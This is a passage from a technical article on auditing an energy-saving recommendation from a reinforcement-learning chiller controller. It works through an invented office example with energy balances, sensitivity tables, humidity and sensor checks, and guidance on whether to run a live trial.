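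Checking the rules can cover conditions that have never occurred, but it only tests them against requirements that someone wrote down. BCOOLER's facility managers found it hard to list every requirement. A verified rule can therefore still fail in a rare condition if the list omits the requirement it breaks or a sensor gives a wrong reading.

The disagreement narrows if engineers verify the limits on a policy's actions instead of the policy itself. BCOOLER had limits of this kind on its settings. In an office, such limits, a fair trial and a tested fallback seem enough, because a failure usually means a warm afternoon and the old rules can take over within minutes. A data centre or an operating theatre may have less time to recover, so its owner has reason to require engineers to verify the policy's behaviour in emergencies that a trial is unlikely to include, such as a chiller failing on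 the hottest day of the year.

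## One recommendation audited step by step

Suppose a learning controller runs the cooling plant of an office building. One warm afternoon it recommends raising the chilled water setpoint from 44°F to 47°F and the pressure difference across the chilled water loop from 14 to 18.5 psi. The second change speeds up the pumps and moves 15% more water. The controller's model forecasts that the plant will draw 12 kW less. The building and the forecast are invented, but both settings lie within the ranges BCOOLER could choose from. As with BCOOLER, the reward counts only the chiller plant's energy.

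The first checks need only a calculator, but the last can take months, so an auditor should run them from quickest to slowest and stop once the decision is clear.

### Restating the claim as a mechanism

The auditor can't check a forecast of 12 kW on its own, so the first step is to write down how the saving is supposed to work. Warmer chilled water should save compressor power by reducing the lift, but it requires more pumping. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Re-tuning Measure Guide* (2023) describes both effects.

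If this mechanism is right, the water should also come back warmer. Suppose the water used to leave at 44°F and warm by 12°F on its way round the building, coming back at 56°F. With 15% more flow, the same heat warms it by only 10.4°F, so water that now leaves at 47°F should come back at 57.4°F. If it still came back at 56°F, the building would be getting 14% less cooling, and much of any saving would come from that reduction.

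A recommendation with no physical way to save energy points to a faulty model or sensor, and the auditor can skip to those checks. This one has a physical way to save energy, so the saving may be real, but published work suggests it would be small at best. *Chiller System Design and Control*, a Trane manual, warns that warmer chilled water typically raises total energy use in plants with variable flow. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory modeled whole-building savings of only 0.1 to 0.3% from adjusting the temperature to suit demand.

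### Balancing the power by component

The next step is to estimate each machine's power separately. ASHE gives a saving of 1.5% per degree Fahrenheit. The table applies the cube law to the pumps and fans, and assumes the tower fans and condenser water pumps draw the same power as before.

| Component | Before | Assumed effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller | 400 kW | 1.5% less power per °F, for 3°F | −18.0 kW |
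| Chilled water pumps | 30 kW | 15% more flow | +15.6 kW |
| **Plant meter** | 430 kW | | **−2.4 kW** |
| Air handlers' fans | 60 kW | 5% more air | +9.5 kW |
| **Plant and fans** | 490 kW | | **+7.1 kW** |

By this balance, the plant saves about 2 kW, not the forecast 12 kW. The forecast could still be right if the chiller saves 2.3% per degree. If the balance had shown a clear loss at the plant under every reasonable assumption, the auditor could reject the recommendation at this step and go straight to checking the model.

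The same kind of balance can help check published results. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) reports that a learned policy cut the electricity used by an Australian university's chillers by 28%. The chillers' average coefficient of performance rose from 8.03 to 8.81, which would cut electricity use by only about 9% for the same amount of cooling. If those averages are representative, the chillers must also have produced about a fifth less cooling. Musgrave and colleagues attribute part of the saving to matching supply more closely to demand. An auditor would want room temperatures before accepting that none of the lost cooling was needed.

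A balance also catches mistakes in units. *Optimal Control of a Data Center Chilled Water Plant with Deep Q-Network* (Zhang, Lin and Yang, 2025) reports that the plant used 814.7 kWh in a month under its ordinary rules. One of its 46.2 kW pumps would use more than that in a day. The unit should probably be megawatt-hours, which would leave the percentage savings unchanged.

### Widening the meter

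The plant's meter doesn't cover the air handlers' fans. With warmer water in the coils, the supply air might leave at 56°F instead of 55°F. To keep a room at 75°F, the fans then have to move about 5% more air, using another 9.5 kW. The building therefore uses about 7 kW more overall even though the reward improves, which points to reward misspecification. If a meter that included the fans had still shown a saving, the auditor could have ruled out the fans' extra power use as the problem and moved on to checking comfort.

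The example's 60 kW of fan power is modest. The *Buildings Energy Data Book* (2012), a US compilation, lists typical design loads for a central system with variable airflow: 1.9 watts per square foot for the chiller, 0.7 for the fans and 0.2 for the chilled water pumps. At those ratios, a system with a 400 kW chiller would have 147 kW of fans and 42 kW of pumps. The per-square-foot figures come from *Energy Consumption Characteristics of Commercial Building HVAC Systems* (Westphalen and Koszalinski, 1999), which explains that air carries heat poorly and that filters, coils and ducts resist its flow. In Australia, HVAC HESS's *Basics of HVAC Energy Efficiency* (2013), a government factsheet, attributes 34% of a typical office's HVAC energy to fans, 27% to cooling and 16% to pumps.

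The faster pumps would draw about 46 kW. If 400 kW is the chiller's full load and the pumps are of typical size, they would reach full speed before delivering the recommended flow.

Musgrave and colleagues' objective counts fewer machines than the one in this example. Their policy sets the flow of chilled water, but the objective includes only the chillers' power and leaves out the pumps. The reported saving of 25.86 MWh over two months averages about 18 kW, so 18 kW of extra pumping would cancel it. They do not report how much energy the pumps used. Omitting a machine distorts the policy's choices only if those choices can change the machine's power. Zhang, Lin and Yang's reward also leaves out the chilled water pumps, along with the air handlers' fans, but this is probably harmless because their policy controls only the tower fans and condenser water pumps, and the chilled water flow stays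 constant.

### Finding where the verdict reverses

The least certain number in the balance is the chiller's saving per degree. *CCSM Measures for Central Chiller Plants* gives 1.7% as a rule of thumb, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Large Commercial Buildings* (2012) gives about 2%, and Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *HVAC energy-saving strategies* gives 2 to 2.5% for newer designs. Keeping everything else the same:

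| Chiller saving per °F | Plant meter | Plant and fans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Saves 2.4 kW | Loses 7.1 kW |
| 1.7% | Saves 4.8 kW | Loses 4.7 kW |
| 2.0% | Saves 8.4 kW | Loses 1.1 kW |
| 2.5% | Saves 14.4 kW | Saves 4.9 kW |

The building breaks even at about 2.1%, which is inside the published range, so the manufacturer's performance data for this chiller are more useful than another rule of thumb.

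The result also depends on other assumptions. At 1.5% per degree, just 1.3% more airflow would use up the plant's saving. The cube law may also overstate the extra pumping. It fits here because the controller raises the pressure across the whole loop. If the controller had left the pressure setpoint alone and the valves had opened instead, part of the pumps' pressure would have stayed constant. With half of it constant, 15% more flow would add 10 kW instead of 16, and the building would lose only 1.5 kW.

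The table also leaves out the heat from the pumps and fans, most of which ends up in the water or the air. If all of the extra 25 kW ended up there, a chiller with a coefficient of performance of 6 would need about 4 kW more to remove it. That would turn the plant's 2 kW saving into a small loss and move the building's break-even point to 2.4%. The remaining steps also leave this heat out.

If the manufacturer's figure is clearly below the break-even point, the owner can reject the recommendation for this afternoon and stop the audit there. The later checks are still useful for finding out why the controller made the recommendation, since it may make the same mistake tomorrow.

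### Humidity and the thermometers

Warmer coils may remove less moisture from the air, and an energy meter can record this as a saving. Suppose that removing moisture accounts for a quarter of the cooling load, and the coils now remove 10% less of it. The load falls by 2.5% and the chiller's power by about 10 kW. The wider meter shows a saving of 3 kW instead of a loss of 7 kW, but the rooms are more humid. The auditor should therefore check the humidity sensors before trusting even the wider meter.

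Damp air would be another sign of a misspecified reward, because it would mean the reward leaves out comfort. The simplest remedy is a constraint, such as returning to 44°F whenever relative humidity in the rooms exceeds 60%. In humid climates, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory recommends letting the supply air go as low as 53°F for extra drying, which is a change in the opposite direction from this recommendation.

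ASHE warns that small sensor discrepancies can cause significant errors in optimisation work. As with BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint, a constant error in the chiller's thermometer hardly affects the saving but does affect whether the new temperature is acceptable. If the thermometer reads 3°F high, the old setpoint was producing water at 41°F, and the new one produces the 44°F that the engineers intended. The saving is then real, but the right response is to recalibrate the thermometer and leave the setpoint at 44°F. The auditor can check for this error in an afternoon by putting a reference thermometer in the pipe, and can rule it out if the reading agrees with the plant's sensor.

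### The model's response and a second simulator

The auditor can now change one setting at a time in the model. Suppose it predicts that the warmer setpoint alone saves 18 kW and that the higher pressure alone adds 6 kW. The first figure agrees with the balance, but the second should be about 16 kW. The model has underestimated the pumping power, and the search selected this recommendation because of that error. If the model had instead predicted a 28 kW saving at the chiller and 16 kW of extra pumping, the auditor would compare the model's chiller response with the manufacturer's data.

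The controller in this example has two faults, and repairing either one alone would not stop the recommendation:

| | Reward covers the plant | Reward also covers the fans |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty pump prediction | Forecasts a 12 kW saving | Forecasts a 2.5 kW saving |
| Corrected pump prediction | Forecasts a 2.4 kW saving | Forecasts a 7.1 kW loss |

A team that fixed the pump model, saw the controller make the same recommendation and concluded that it must be sound would be wrong.

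A second simulator takes longer because somebody has to build or adapt one with realistic coils, valves and fans. Its main use here is to test the assumed 5% increase in airflow. The auditor should change only the two settings and keep the load and weather the same. If the building uses more energy across the plausible range of coil and fan sizes, there is no reason to try the change on the real plant. A saving would be evidence of a real physical effect, provided the second simulator's chiller and pump curves didn't come from the original model.

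Running a different optimiser in the same simulator is a weaker test. In the data centre study, Zhang and colleagues found that model predictive control saved 15.9% and the learned policy 15.4%, with similar actions. The agreement suggests that the learning algorithm had not failed, but both methods used the same plant model and would have shared its errors.

The simulator can also show when warmer water does save energy. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's 2023 guide suggests 42°F when the cooling coils' valves are 60% open on average, rising to 48°F when they are only 30% open. Its 2012 training material recommends moving the setpoint half a degree at a time and lowering it again if the pumps pass 80% speed. At light load the coils have spare capacity, so the setpoint can rise without making the pumps and fans work much harder. A controller limited in this way might save energy where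 the warm-afternoon recommendation did not.

### Whether to run a live trial

A matched trial would measure the net effect directly, but the effect is only about 1.4% (7 kW in 490). If daily energy use varies by 10% after matching for weather and load, distinguishing that effect from zero would take about two years of alternating between the settings. At 12 cents per kWh and 3,000 hours of operation, 7 kW is worth about $2,500 a year, so the owner should stop before running the trial.

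Metering the pumps and fans separately would take less testing on the real plant. Pump power should rise by 52% and fan power by 16%, which is enough to detect within about a week of alternating days. These measurements would replace two of the assumptions in the balance. The chiller's 4.5% saving would take about eleven weeks to detect with the same daily variation, so the manufacturer's data remain the quicker source for that figure.

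A full trial makes more sense for the version that warms the water only at light load, if the balance and the simulator both predict a saving large enough to measure. If the wider meter then showed a saving with temperature and humidity unchanged, that would support a real physical effect, regardless of the original forecast.

### Findings and actions

In this example, the auditor would reject the recommendation, correct the pump model and add the fans to the reward. Other findings would call for other actions:

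| Finding | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The wider meter shows a saving in a fair trial, and the rooms stay comfortable | Real physics | Accept, and keep the fallback |
| The saving holds only at light load, or the rooms become damp | Real physics within limits, or a reward that omits humidity | Add a constraint on pump speed, valve position or humidity |
| The plant saves energy but the building uses more | Reward misspecification | Change the reward to include the fans |
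| The model misjudges the effect of a setting | Exploitation of a model error | Repair the model and run the search again |
| A reference thermometer disagrees with the plant's sensor | Sensor error | Recalibrate, correct the old data and reconsider the setpoint |
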